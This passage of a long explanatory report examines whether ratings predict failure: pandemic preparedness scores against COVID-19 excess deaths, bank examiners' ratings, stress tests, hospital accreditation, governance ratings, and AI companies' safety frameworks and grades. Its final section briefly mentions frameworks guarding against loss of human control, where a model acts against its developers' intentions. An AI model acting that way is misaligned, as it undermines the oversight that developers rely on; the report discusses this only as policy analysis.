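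Supply is a likely reason. Rich countries had reserved doses in advance, and a health ministry without doses can't vaccinate people, however good its clinics are. When Hulland Frame adjusted for a measure of social and economic development, the link between measles coverage and reaching the thresholds sooner was no longer significant. The link held among the 53 countries with measles coverage below 90 per cent, but that analysis did not adjust for development.

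## Whether the scores say anything that national wealth does not

Like measles coverage, whole scorecards may predict results only because they reflect general development. Countries with high scores tend to be rich and well governed, and they might have lost fewer people even without their pandemic plans. The evidence suggests that the GHS Index captures some real preparation, but that the part that predicted deaths mostly reflects wealth and good government.

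### Fifty-nine countries over five years

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested this directly. They used only countries with complete monthly death records from January 2015 to December 2024, so they did not need a model to fill in missing deaths. Of the 127 countries in their database, 63 had such records, and 59 of those also had index scores. For each country, the researchers fitted a straight line to yearly deaths from 2015 to 2019 and extended it to 2024 to get the expected number. They then calculated:

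excess mortality ratio = (actual deaths − expected deaths) ÷ expected deaths

A country with 100,000 expected deaths and 112,000 actual deaths has a ratio of 0.12. Dividing by expected deaths adjusts partly for age, because a country with many old people has more expected deaths. Jang and colleagues then grouped the countries into advanced and emerging market economies, using the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classification.

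Excess mortality peaked in 2020 and 2021 and was higher in the emerging economies in both years. The gap was widest, and statistically significant, in 2021. From 2022, both groups moved back towards normal. When the researchers subtracted officially reported COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021, the typical advanced economy had almost no excess mortality left, but the typical emerging one still had about 10 per cent. They attribute the remainder to disrupted health care and other strains, though some of it could be COVID-19 deaths that officials missed.

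Across all 59 countries, those with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was weak from 2022 to 2024. When Jang and colleagues examined the two groups separately, the link shrank, and in most years it was not significant in either group. They conclude that the index may work better as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor among countries at a similar economic level.

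### How two groups can create a link

Eight invented countries show how a strong link can appear in pooled data and disappear within groups. Excess mortality here is the percentage by which deaths exceeded the expected number.

| Country | Income group | Preparedness score | Excess mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower | 30 | 21% |
| B | Lower | 35 | 18% |
| C | Lower | 40 | 24% |
| D | Lower | 45 | 19% |
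| E | Higher | 55 | 7% |
| F | Higher | 60 | 10% |
| G | Higher | 65 | 4% |
| H | Higher | 70 | 9% |

Across all eight countries, the correlation between score and excess mortality is −0.86, and excess mortality is on average 4.3 percentage points lower for every ten additional points. Within each income group, the correlation is exactly zero. The lower-income countries have an average score of 37.5 and average excess mortality of 20.5 per cent, while the higher-income countries average 62.5 and 7.5 per cent. The correlation across all eight countries comes entirely from the difference between these group averages.

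The score would still help someone who knew nothing else about these countries, because it accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in excess mortality. But income group alone accounts for 89 per cent, and adding the score does not improve the prediction. If country A's health ministry raised its score from 30 to 45, the line fitted to all the countries together would predict 6.5 percentage points less excess mortality, but the figures for the other lower-income countries give no reason to expect any improvement.

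### How far to trust the 59-country result

In the real data, the correlation was weaker within each group than across all countries, but it may not have been zero. The groups were small, with about 35 advanced and 24 emerging economies, judging by the study's confidence intervals. With 24 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.40 to be statistically significant, compared with −0.26 for all 59. If the true correlation within each group were −0.3, a study of this size would miss it more than half the time in each group. The study also included few poor countries, because most of them don't keep complete monthly death records.

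Scores vary less within the groups of advanced and emerging economies than across all countries, which also makes a correlation harder to find. This effect is small for the overall score, because about three-quarters of the variation lies within the two groups, judging by the published averages and standard deviations. It is larger for the risk environment category, where advanced economies average 76.0 and emerging economies 59.6, and more than half of the variation lies between the groups.

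On the other hand, two groups are a crude way to adjust for wealth, because large differences in income remain within each one. Wealth could still have explained any link that remained. Even this rough adjustment weakened the link, which counts against the index.

Goldschmidt found that higher scores went with fewer deaths by July 2021 among neighbouring European countries. This may not be a counterexample, because the correlation could reflect the same difference between groups. His sample included Bulgaria and Hungary, which the IMF classes as emerging economies, alongside much richer countries in western Europe.

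Economist Impact scored the 2021 edition of the index during the pandemic, but Jang and colleagues treat it as a measure of pre-pandemic capacity. On some questions, Economist Impact gave partial credit for a plan that covered only one disease, and most countries that received this credit had a plan for COVID-19.

One result from the 59 countries does suggest a benefit from preparation. When Jang and colleagues put all six index categories and the economic group into a single regression for 2021, higher scores for detection and risk environment were still significantly associated with lower excess mortality. The detection result is worth testing again, but it is not yet strong evidence, because the categories overlap and the regression covered only 59 countries in one year. In the larger study by Ledesma and colleagues, detection had the smallest income-adjusted coefficient of the six categories.

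Jang and colleagues also suggest that countries may need a working minimum in a few capacities before they benefit. That is plausible, but they fitted straight lines, which can't reveal a threshold.

### Why the two main studies disagree

Bollyky and colleagues found no link between the index and pandemic results, while Ledesma and colleagues found that higher-scoring countries had fewer deaths, even after adjusting for income. Both teams used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), so the disagreement must come largely from how they analyzed those estimates.

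Bollyky and colleagues tested infections and deaths per infection separately, whereas Ledesma and colleagues tested excess deaths, which combine the two. Suppose better-prepared countries had 15 per cent fewer infections and 15 per cent fewer deaths per infection. Each effect might be too small to detect, but together they would mean 28 per cent fewer deaths (1 − 0.85 × 0.85). Excess deaths also include deaths from other causes, some of which a strong health system might prevent.

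The studies' different adjustments probably matter more. Ledesma and colleagues put income in the same regression as the index. Bollyky and colleagues' two-stage method removed the effects of income and many other factors from the outcome but not from the index. This shrinks the index's coefficient by the share of the index's variation that those factors explain. The index's correlation of 0.44 with income would alone shrink the coefficient by about a fifth (0.44² ≈ 0.19). The other factors could shrink it further, because many of them also differ between rich and poor countries.

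The teams may also have measured income differently. Bollyky and colleagues used the logarithm of income, so a doubling counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one. Ledesma and colleagues don't mention doing this. If they entered income in dollars, their regression treated the gap between $1,000 and $5,000 a person the same as the gap between $51,000 and $55,000. The index could then appear to explain differences between poor and middle-income countries that are really due to wealth.

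The teams also handled uncertainty differently. Bollyky and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with different plausible values for each country's infections and deaths, which makes a weak link harder to confirm. Ledesma and colleagues used the institute's best estimates.

The study periods differed by only three months, so they explain less of the disagreement. The significance thresholds don't explain it, because Ledesma and colleagues' result for the overall score would have passed the threshold that Bollyky and colleagues used.

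Ledesma and colleagues tested whether countries with higher scores lost fewer people than others with similar age profiles and incomes, while Bollyky and colleagues tested whether the index explained anything further after adjusting for many differences between countries. If the score mostly tracks general development, we would expect a link in the first study but not the second. The same pattern could also appear if there was a modest real benefit that the stricter method missed.

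### Whether the death estimates favour high scorers

IHME's estimates may themselves make countries with high scores look better. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the institute found weekly or monthly death records from the pandemic for only 74 of the 191 countries and territories it covered. To fill the gaps, the institute built a model that predicts excess deaths from 15 inputs.

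Four of the inputs concern the pandemic itself: infections, reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of infections that tests detected, and how much people moved around. The other 11 are:

- access to good health care;
- universal health coverage;
- hospital admissions per person;
- the quality of death registration;
- the share of people aged 75 or over;
- the overall death rate;
- death rates from diabetes, heart disease and HIV (three inputs);
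- smoking;
- latitude.

Several of these overlap with the index's health system and detection categories. *Global health security and universal health coverage* reports that, across 183 countries, the 2019 index correlated at about 0.6 with three of the four parts of WHO's universal health coverage index. WHO's measure of coverage differs from the institute's, but the correlations suggest that the overlap is substantial.

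Wang and colleagues selected model inputs whose effect on deaths ran in a sensible direction. If better health care lowers the model's estimate of deaths, a country with good health care and no death records gets a lower estimate whether or not it coped well. That country probably also has a higher index score, so part of the link between the index and survival would be circular.

Some excess death estimates contain little information about the country they describe. Tajikistan and Turkmenistan have the same estimate, 160.6 per 100,000 people, which is also the figure for Central Asia as a whole. Comparing such a figure with a country's preparedness score can't show whether preparation helped there.

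It is hard to tell how much of the link is circular. If the overlap worked mainly through access to health care, the index's items on access should correlate strongly with mortality. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the correlations are only −0.11 for access to quality health care and 0.14 for health care access more broadly. But the item on health staff and facilities has a correlation of −0.41, which could reflect either a real benefit or the model's inputs.

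The 59-country study is a better check because it uses recorded deaths. The pooled link appears there too, so the overlap can't have created all of it. But few of those countries are poor, and the institute's estimates depend on the model mainly in poor countries.

### What the index measures besides wealth

Before there was much COVID-19 data, *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019* (Boyd, Wilson and Nelson, 2020) compared countries' scores with the share of their deaths in 2017 that came from infections, childbirth, newborn conditions and poor nutrition. Countries with higher scores tended to have a smaller share of these deaths (rank correlation −0.56). After adjustment for income and population, the share was 4.8 per cent lower for every ten extra points on the index.

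Almost any measure of development would have done well on this test, because many people in poor countries die young from infections, while people in rich countries usually live long enough to die of heart disease or cancer. When the analysis also included education, political stability and health spending, only education and political stability had significant links with these deaths, which suggests the index no longer added anything. The deaths also came two years before the scores, so the comparison does not test prediction.

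The study's other results help show what each category measures. The table lists them beside Ledesma and colleagues' correlations with COVID-19 mortality. The COVID-19 column uses the 2021 index and a different type of correlation, so the order of the categories is a better comparison than the exact figures.

| Category | Link with income | Link with share of deaths from communicable and related causes | Link with COVID-19 mortality ratio |
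|---|---|---|---|
| Risk environment | 0.91 | −0.71 | −0.59 |
| Health system | 0.56 | −0.60 | −0.29 |
| Prevention | 0.52 | −0.57 | −0.32 |
| Rapid response | 0.40 | −0.37 | −0.34 |
| Detection and reporting | 0.37 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| International norms | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.21 |

The categories that track income most closely generally also track deaths most closely. Risk environment ranks first in every column and international norms ranks last.

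Still, the index isn't only a measure of wealth. Income, education, population, health spending and political stability together explain half of the variation in overall scores, and preparation probably explains some of the rest. Boyd and colleagues found that countries with SARS cases in 2003 scored 8.2 points higher than countries with similar incomes. Those with more than one case scored 26 points higher for detection.

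The 31 countries that received American health security aid between 2014 and 2019 scored 6 points higher overall than countries in the same region with similar incomes. The difference was largest for detection, at 9.9 points, and smallest for risk environment, at 1.1. The aid may have built real capacity, but countries already interested in preparedness may also have been more likely to get it.

Experience and investment therefore seem to have raised scores in ways that income doesn't explain. But the scores rose most in detection, which has one of the weaker links with COVID-19 deaths. The index can be a reasonable measure of preparation even if most of its predictive power comes from something else.

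### Government and society

Rose and colleagues tested whether social and political conditions missing from the 2019 index helped explain the results. Their regressions combined 12 items from the index with measures of perceived corruption, social cohesion and polarisation. They also included the share of people over 65, island status, earlier coronavirus outbreaks and the strictness of restrictions.

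Countries with lower perceived corruption and those with greater social cohesion had fewer excess deaths at every stage. Each point of lower perceived corruption on a 100-point scale was associated with 1.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 people after 100 days and 3.7 fewer after 500 days. Less polarised countries had significantly fewer deaths at 100 days, but the association was no longer significant by day 500 (p = 0.317).

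The researchers recommend considering such measures for future editions. But their results don't show that these measures add information beyond national wealth, because income is not among the variables listed for the regressions. Rich countries tend to have less perceived corruption, so the corruption measure may partly stand in for income.

Better scores on several index items were associated with worse outcomes. For example, countries that scored higher for exercising their response plans had more deaths at 100 days, as did those with lower political and security risk. Rose and colleagues think better-governed countries record more of their deaths. In support, they note that countries with excess death estimates averaged 57.9 for surveillance and reporting, compared with 22.5 for countries without them.

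That may be part of the explanation. But when Ledesma and colleagues tested the item on political and security risk alone, it had one of the strongest links with lower mortality (−0.57). Rose and colleagues tested it together with corruption and social cohesion. When a regression contains several measures of good government, each coefficient shows only what that measure adds to the others, and its sign can easily change. The regressions are therefore a poor guide to which measure belongs in the index.

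The best evidence that government matters apart from wealth comes from the risk environment category. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, adjusting for income barely changed that category's coefficient, from −0.33 to −0.30 for every five points. The coefficient for prevention fell from −0.19 to −0.11, and that for health systems from −0.18 to −0.10. The risk environment link was also the only one that held with other estimates of deaths.

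A capable government and a less divided society plausibly save lives in a pandemic. But this category's rank correlation with income is 0.91, so few countries are rich and badly governed, or poor and well governed, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If Ledesma and colleagues did enter income in dollars, this category is also the most likely to reflect any effect of income that their adjustment missed.

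By 2021, Economist Impact, one of the index's producers, had written that risk environment and health systems proved "tremendously important" in countries' responses to COVID-19. The switch to equal weights raised risk environment's share of the score from 12.8 to 16.7 per cent. This may make the index better at forecasting, but only a later emergency can test that, because the producers made the change after seeing how countries had fared.

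A forecaster could get much of the same information from national income or a general measure of government. A health ministry can't do much with that information, because literacy, inequality and political stability usually take many years to change and are mostly outside the ministry's control. The ministry can train epidemiologists and improve its laboratories within a few years, but there is much weaker evidence that higher scores for those capacities predict fewer deaths.

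## Whether ratings of banks, hospitals and companies predict failure

COVID-19 tested the pandemic scorecards only once, but researchers can compare ratings of banks, hospitals and companies with many later bank failures, patient deaths and corrections to company accounts. Confidential ratings by American bank examiners predict failure within a year very well, but predict failure several years away much less well. Some banks passed European stress tests and soon needed rescuing. Hospital accreditation and commercial ratings of corporate governance have had weak or mixed links with later results.

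### Bank examiners' ratings

American supervisors usually examine a bank every 12 or 18 months and rate it from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The rating, called CAMELS, covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors keep the ratings confidential, but Correia, Luck and Verner had access to them for *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), which compares the ratings with about 550 failures among some 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023.

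In the last year before a bank failed, 70 per cent of ratings were 5 and only 7 per cent were 1 or 2. Among all banks, 89 per cent were rated 1 or 2. Banks rated 5 had a 30 per cent chance of failing within three years, compared with 6 per cent for those rated 4 and almost nothing for those rated 1 or 2. *The contribution of on-site examination ratings* found a similar pattern, in which a downgrade raised the risk of failure more for banks that were already weak.

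Correia and his co-authors also tested how far ahead the ratings could predict failure. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a bank that fails a higher risk than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The table compares the ratings with a model that uses income, funding and loan growth from banks' published accounts. To imitate real forecasting, each prediction uses only data from earlier years.

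| When the bank failed | CAMELS rating | Published accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In two to three years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In four to five years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The ratings predict failure slightly better than the accounts one year ahead, but clearly worse beyond that. One reason is that examiners reacted little to rapid loan growth. The banks that expanded fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than those of other banks. Few banks had poor ratings between 2000 and 2007, when lending was booming. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors, like investors, may overlook risks in good times, and that it is politically difficult to restrain a bank that still looks healthy.

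Even an AUC of 0.96 leaves many false alarms, because failures are rare. In an average year, about 29 of every 10,000 banks fail. A cut-off that catches 90 per cent of them also flags about 5 per cent of the others, so a supervisor of 10,000 banks would have a list of 26 that will fail and about 500 that won't. The list is still useful for deciding where to send examiners.

The one-year result also looks better than a pure forecast would, because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes. Correia and colleagues measured the effect of supervision using banks that alternate between state examiners and stricter federal ones. Which examiner these banks had as the 2008 financial crisis began was close to random. Those with federal examiners were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect given the average failure rate of 3.4 per cent. Part of the link between a bad rating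 and failure therefore comes from the supervisors' own actions. Still, the banks that failed were in real trouble, as the average failure cost the deposit insurance fund 23 cents for every dollar of the bank's assets.

Supervisors' ratings can also look less accurate because banks act on them. If a bad rating leads a bank to raise money and survive, the rating counts as a false alarm even though it helped prevent a failure.

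Silicon Valley Bank had a satisfactory rating of 2 before it failed in March 2023. Such misses are rare, but the AUC gives a small rural bank the same weight as one whose failure causes alarm across the banking system. A rating can therefore have an excellent AUC and still miss the most important failure.

### How quickly a rating goes out of date

During the wave of bank failures in the late 1980s, some banks went several years between examinations. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, used these gaps to test how long a rating stays informative. (The rating then had five parts and did not cover sensitivity to market risk.) They ranked 9,880 banks by their latest rating at the end of 1987, then counted how many of the 244 banks that failed between April 1988 and March 1990 were in the worst tenth.

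For comparison, they built a model from seven figures in the banks' published accounts, such as equity, overdue loans and income. They fitted it to failures in 1986–88 and used it to predict the later ones. The table shows the share of failed banks that each method placed in the tenth of banks it rated worst.

| Date of the data behind the rating | Banks | Examiners' ratings | Model from accounts |
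|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any time in 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings up to two quarters old were about as good as the model. Including ratings one quarter older lowered their success rate by ten percentage points, and ratings at least a year old missed about four failures in ten. The oldest ratings may look especially bad because supervisors re-examine banks sooner when they are worried about them. The banks they had not examined for a year were mostly ones they had thought healthy, so failures among them were more likely to be surprises. But the model identified 95 per cent of those failures, so the accounts already contained warning signs.

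Examiners make a bank's accounts more accurate, because they can require it to admit losses. In the data from Correia and colleagues, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 per cent chance of revising its reported equity downwards after an examination, and a 2 per cent chance of revising it upwards. Without the visits, the model would have used less accurate figures, so these results do not show that visiting a bank adds little to reading its accounts.

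### Simple and complex measures of capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its creditors do. Under international rules, regulators judge whether a bank has enough capital by comparing it with the bank's assets, counting an asset for less if they consider it safe. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital, $60 billion of government bonds that count as riskless and $40 billion of loans that count in full. Its risk-weighted capital ratio is 12.5 per cent (5 ÷ 40). Its leverage ratio, which counts all assets equally, is 5 per cent (5 ÷ 100). If the bonds turn out to be risky, the risk-weighted ratio will have greatly overstated the bank's ability to absorb losses.

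*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) compared such measures for 116 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of the banks had failed or needed enough government support to count as failures. For each measure, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated the failed banks from the survivors. The last column below shows the percentage of failed banks that this cut-off flagged minus the percentage of survivors it flagged, so a perfect measure would score 100 and a useless one 0.

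| Measure | Median, failed banks | Median, survivors | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.5% | 4.7% | about 40 |
| Loans divided by deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | about 34 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.9% | 8.3% | about 22 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 0.91 | 0.92 | about 14 |

The net stable funding ratio weights many kinds of assets and debts by how quickly a bank could lose or sell them. It performed worse than the simpler ratio of loans to deposits. The leverage ratio did best of the four, flagging 74 per cent of the failed banks, but it also flagged 35 per cent of the survivors. The researchers chose the cut-offs knowing which banks had failed, so these results are not real forecasts. The risk-weighted ratios followed an early version of the rules, with only a few categories of risk, so the comparison provides little evidence about the far more complex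 rules that replaced them.

Aikman and colleagues explain how a simpler measure can predict better by splitting the error of a prediction into parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a model makes on average because it leaves things out. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it were fitted to different past cases. Noise is error that no model can remove. A complex model usually has less bias, but with few past cases its many weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, which increases the variance. A crude rule with no weights to estimate can then be more accurate overall.

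Combining measures can also hide a serious weakness. The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of only 1.7 per cent, but its market value was high relative to its risk-weighted assets. A weighted sum like the GHS Index's would let the strength offset the weakness. Aikman and colleagues tried a short series of yes-or-no questions, in which a leverage ratio below about 4.1 per cent was enough to flag a bank. The method flagged UBS, which later needed rescuing, but missed the American bank Wachovia because the questions did not cover its risky mortgages. It flagged 82 per cent of the banks that failed, but also half of those that survived.

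Other studies support the leverage ratio for large banks. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, examined 417 failures from 2008 to 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, while both were useful for smaller ones. Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013), in *Bank Capital*, studied share prices instead of failures at banks in 12 countries from 2006 to 2009. Before the crisis, a bank's capital had little relation to its later share returns. During the crisis, better-capitalised banks had higher returns, and for large banks the leverage ratio was more closely related to returns than the risk-weighted ratio was.

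The World Bank's *Bank Capital Regulations*, a summary of that research, suggests investors thought that large banks could manipulate the risk weights, or at least that the weights did not reflect the real risks. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because most countries did not regulate it, so banks had less reason to make it look better. Aikman and colleagues found that it predicted less well among American banks, which already had to meet a leverage requirement. This fits the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people have to meet it. But the American group was small, and a minimum requirement also makes banks' ratios more alike, which weakens prediction even if no bank manipulates its ratio.

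### The European stress tests

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined crisis. The European Union's 2011 test covered 90 banks with over 65 per cent of the EU's banking assets, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011). Regulators published the results on 15 July, and the French-Belgian bank Dexia announced that it did not need to raise more capital. Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests* (2011) quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that Dexia had come out as one of the safest banks in Europe. Dexia took a government bailout 86 days after passing. A column republished by Value Investing World (2011) points out that Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks had also passed in 2010 and collapsed soon after.

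The 2011 scenario did not include a government defaulting on its debt, which was what investors feared, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*. A European Commission spokesperson defended the test by saying that the market for government debt had worsened since July, Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports. That is a weak defence, because a stress test is supposed to cover worsening conditions. A pass meant that a bank could survive the regulators' scenario, which left out the crisis that was developing.

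The regulators may also have had a reason to avoid alarming results. Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, admitted afterwards that "we did not manage to reassure markets on the solidity of European banks". A rater that wants to reassure people will find it harder to publish a bad result or to test for the disaster they fear most. The republished column says that the authorities rigged the rules so that only a few unimportant banks would fail. The three rescues don't prove that, nor do they show how often the tests were wrong. Measuring that would require comparing the later rescue rates of all the banks that passed and all those that failed.

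### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, can have a state agency inspect them or pay an independent organisation for accreditation. About three-quarters choose accreditation. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had inspected, using 4.2 million admissions of older patients in 2014. The study adjusted for factors including the patients' age and other illnesses and the hospital's size and location.

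| Within 30 days | Accredited | State inspection | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | <0.001 |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. The lower death rate for medical conditions could still be real, and would mean about one fewer death for every 250 patients. A difference of that size matters across a country but would be little help to a patient choosing a hospital. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher in surveys.

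Lam and colleagues suggest that inspectors look mostly at a hospital's structure and procedures, and less at whether its patients recover. That resembles the complaint that pandemic scorecards measured laboratories and plans. But the study compares two kinds of inspection, so it can't measure the effect of inspection itself. State agencies inspected every year without warning, while the largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, inspected every 18 to 36 months. Some of the inspections, which dated from 2014 to 2017, took place after the patients were admitted, so an additional analysis used the 2015 results of hospitals accredited in 2014.

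The choice of accreditor also seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 1,043 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission or its rival DNV. Of 24 measures, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and one such result in 24 tests could easily be due to chance.

Studies that include other countries are more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reported that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation. However, it compared the same hospitals before and after, so it can't separate the effect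 of accreditation from general progress in treatment. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a comparison group and found no significant improvement and a possible rise in hospital deaths.

Some of the more encouraging studies measured how fully hospitals complied with the accreditor's standards. In several cited by the review, hospitals that met more of the standards had lower death rates than those that met few. In the Korean study, deaths were also lower at hospitals that met the standards for patient care. A simple pass doesn't distinguish a hospital that barely qualifies from an excellent one, so it may leave out much of what the inspectors learned. However, other studies in the review found no link between compliance and death rates. Where there is a link, the reason may be that well-run hospitals both comply more fully and treat patients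 better.

### Ratings of corporate governance

Commercial firms rate how well companies are governed, using facts such as how independent the directors are from management. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010), in *Rating the Ratings*, compared several of these ratings of American companies with later outcomes, including corrections to published accounts, shareholder lawsuits and financial performance. They concluded that the ratings did not predict these outcomes well enough to justify the claims of the firms that sold them. The ratings also agreed poorly with one another, so they can't all have been good measures of the same thing. One rating that relied heavily on accounting figures did somewhat better than the rest.

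A company can add independent directors without changing how its board behaves, which may be one reason such ratings predict poorly. Accounting figures are more directly related to the outcomes being predicted, since a company whose figures look odd may well have to correct them.

### What the better ratings had in common

The evidence most strongly supports updating ratings frequently. Cole and Gunther found that the ratings became much less useful after about half a year, although the examiners and their methods were the same. A model using quarterly accounts did better, largely because its figures were always recent. The GHS Index described countries as they were months before COVID-19 began, and many of the JEE scores were older.

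Inside access helps, but the European tests show that it is not enough. National supervisors took part in them, and the main problem was the choice of scenario. American bank examinations seem to be valuable because examiners can check a bank's figures and have them corrected. This benefits everyone who uses the accounts, including people who never see the confidential rating.

A rater also needs past failures to learn from. Cole and Gunther say that a model like theirs typically requires 50 to 100 failures, more than the United States had in any single year from the mid-1930s to the early 1980s. Where failures are scarce, researchers can predict something else. *Forecasting Bank Leverage* predicts banks' leverage ratios, which are available even when no bank fails. The method showed some promise, but its accuracy fell during the crisis years, when good predictions would have been most useful.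 Testing pandemic scorecards against ordinary outbreaks could have the same weakness.

The evidence on gaming is less direct. Banks can't publicise their CAMELS ratings, which are confidential, but they still have good reasons to want good ones. Supervisors examine weak banks more often, and more than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had faced public enforcement action beforehand. The ratings predict well despite this pressure, probably because examiners don't have to accept a bank's own account of its condition. Even a modest reward for a good score could distort a rating that relies on what an organisation chooses to report.

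Bank failure is also unusually easy to predict, because a typical failing bank loses capital gradually over about five years, and capital is one of the things examiners rate. A pandemic or a sudden accident may give much less warning, and the outcome may depend on decisions that nobody has yet had to make.

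## How AI companies are rated and whether the ratings agree

Unlike bank examiners, who can inspect a bank's books and make it correct them, the groups that rate AI companies rarely have inside access and work mostly from what the companies publish. Their rankings agree fairly well with one another, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the rankings predict performance in a crisis. The raters share some sources, and the companies that usually rank highest do not stand out on the few questions about emergencies.

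### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would contain. The company first identifies the dangers, which usually include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft,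 and others stop users from getting dangerous help. For loss of control, the company also needs evidence that the model won't act against its developers' intentions. The framework should name who decides whether the safeguards are good enough and commit the company to pausing development or release if they aren't.

Suppose tests show that a company's new model could help a biology graduate make a known biological weapon. That crosses a threshold, so the company must protect the model's weights against criminal gangs and show that its filters block nearly all requests for such help. A named officer checks both. If the filters fail, the company delays the model's release until it has fixed them.

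Real frameworks are usually vaguer. Most companies describe their thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would count as meaningful. OpenAI has one of the few measurable thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach it if it produced generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and kept this up for several months.

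The next table compares five frameworks, using the evidence and reviewers' comments in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Harm it aims to prevent | Capability levels | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage | Two for each danger | A Responsible Scaling Officer has a defined role |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High, critical | A Safety Advisory Group, which company leaders can overrule |
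| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no figure | Tracked, critical | Unclear who could stop a release |
| Meta | Eight described outcomes, with no overall figure | Moderate or lower, high, critical | No stated board power over releases |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Test scores for some dangers | No defined decision-maker |

These definitions differ so much that two companies could both keep their promises while accepting very different risks. Anthropic's figure comes from the newer of its two policies, which was written to address legal requirements, and matches California law's definition of catastrophic risk. Its older policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses the same term for much larger disasters, such as threats to human existence.

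The pause conditions matter most in an emergency, but they are vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its critical level, but the promise does not cover withdrawing a model it has already released. xAI writes only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Several companies have since weakened their promises to pause, some by making them depend on what competitors do.

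### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. The July 2026 edition, called Summer 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
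| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk identification, thresholds, safeguards | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, safety research | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reporting | B+ |

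The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent all nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies. Each expert graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute counted an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0. It averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

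The table sets the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, from December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | C+ | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | C | Both times |
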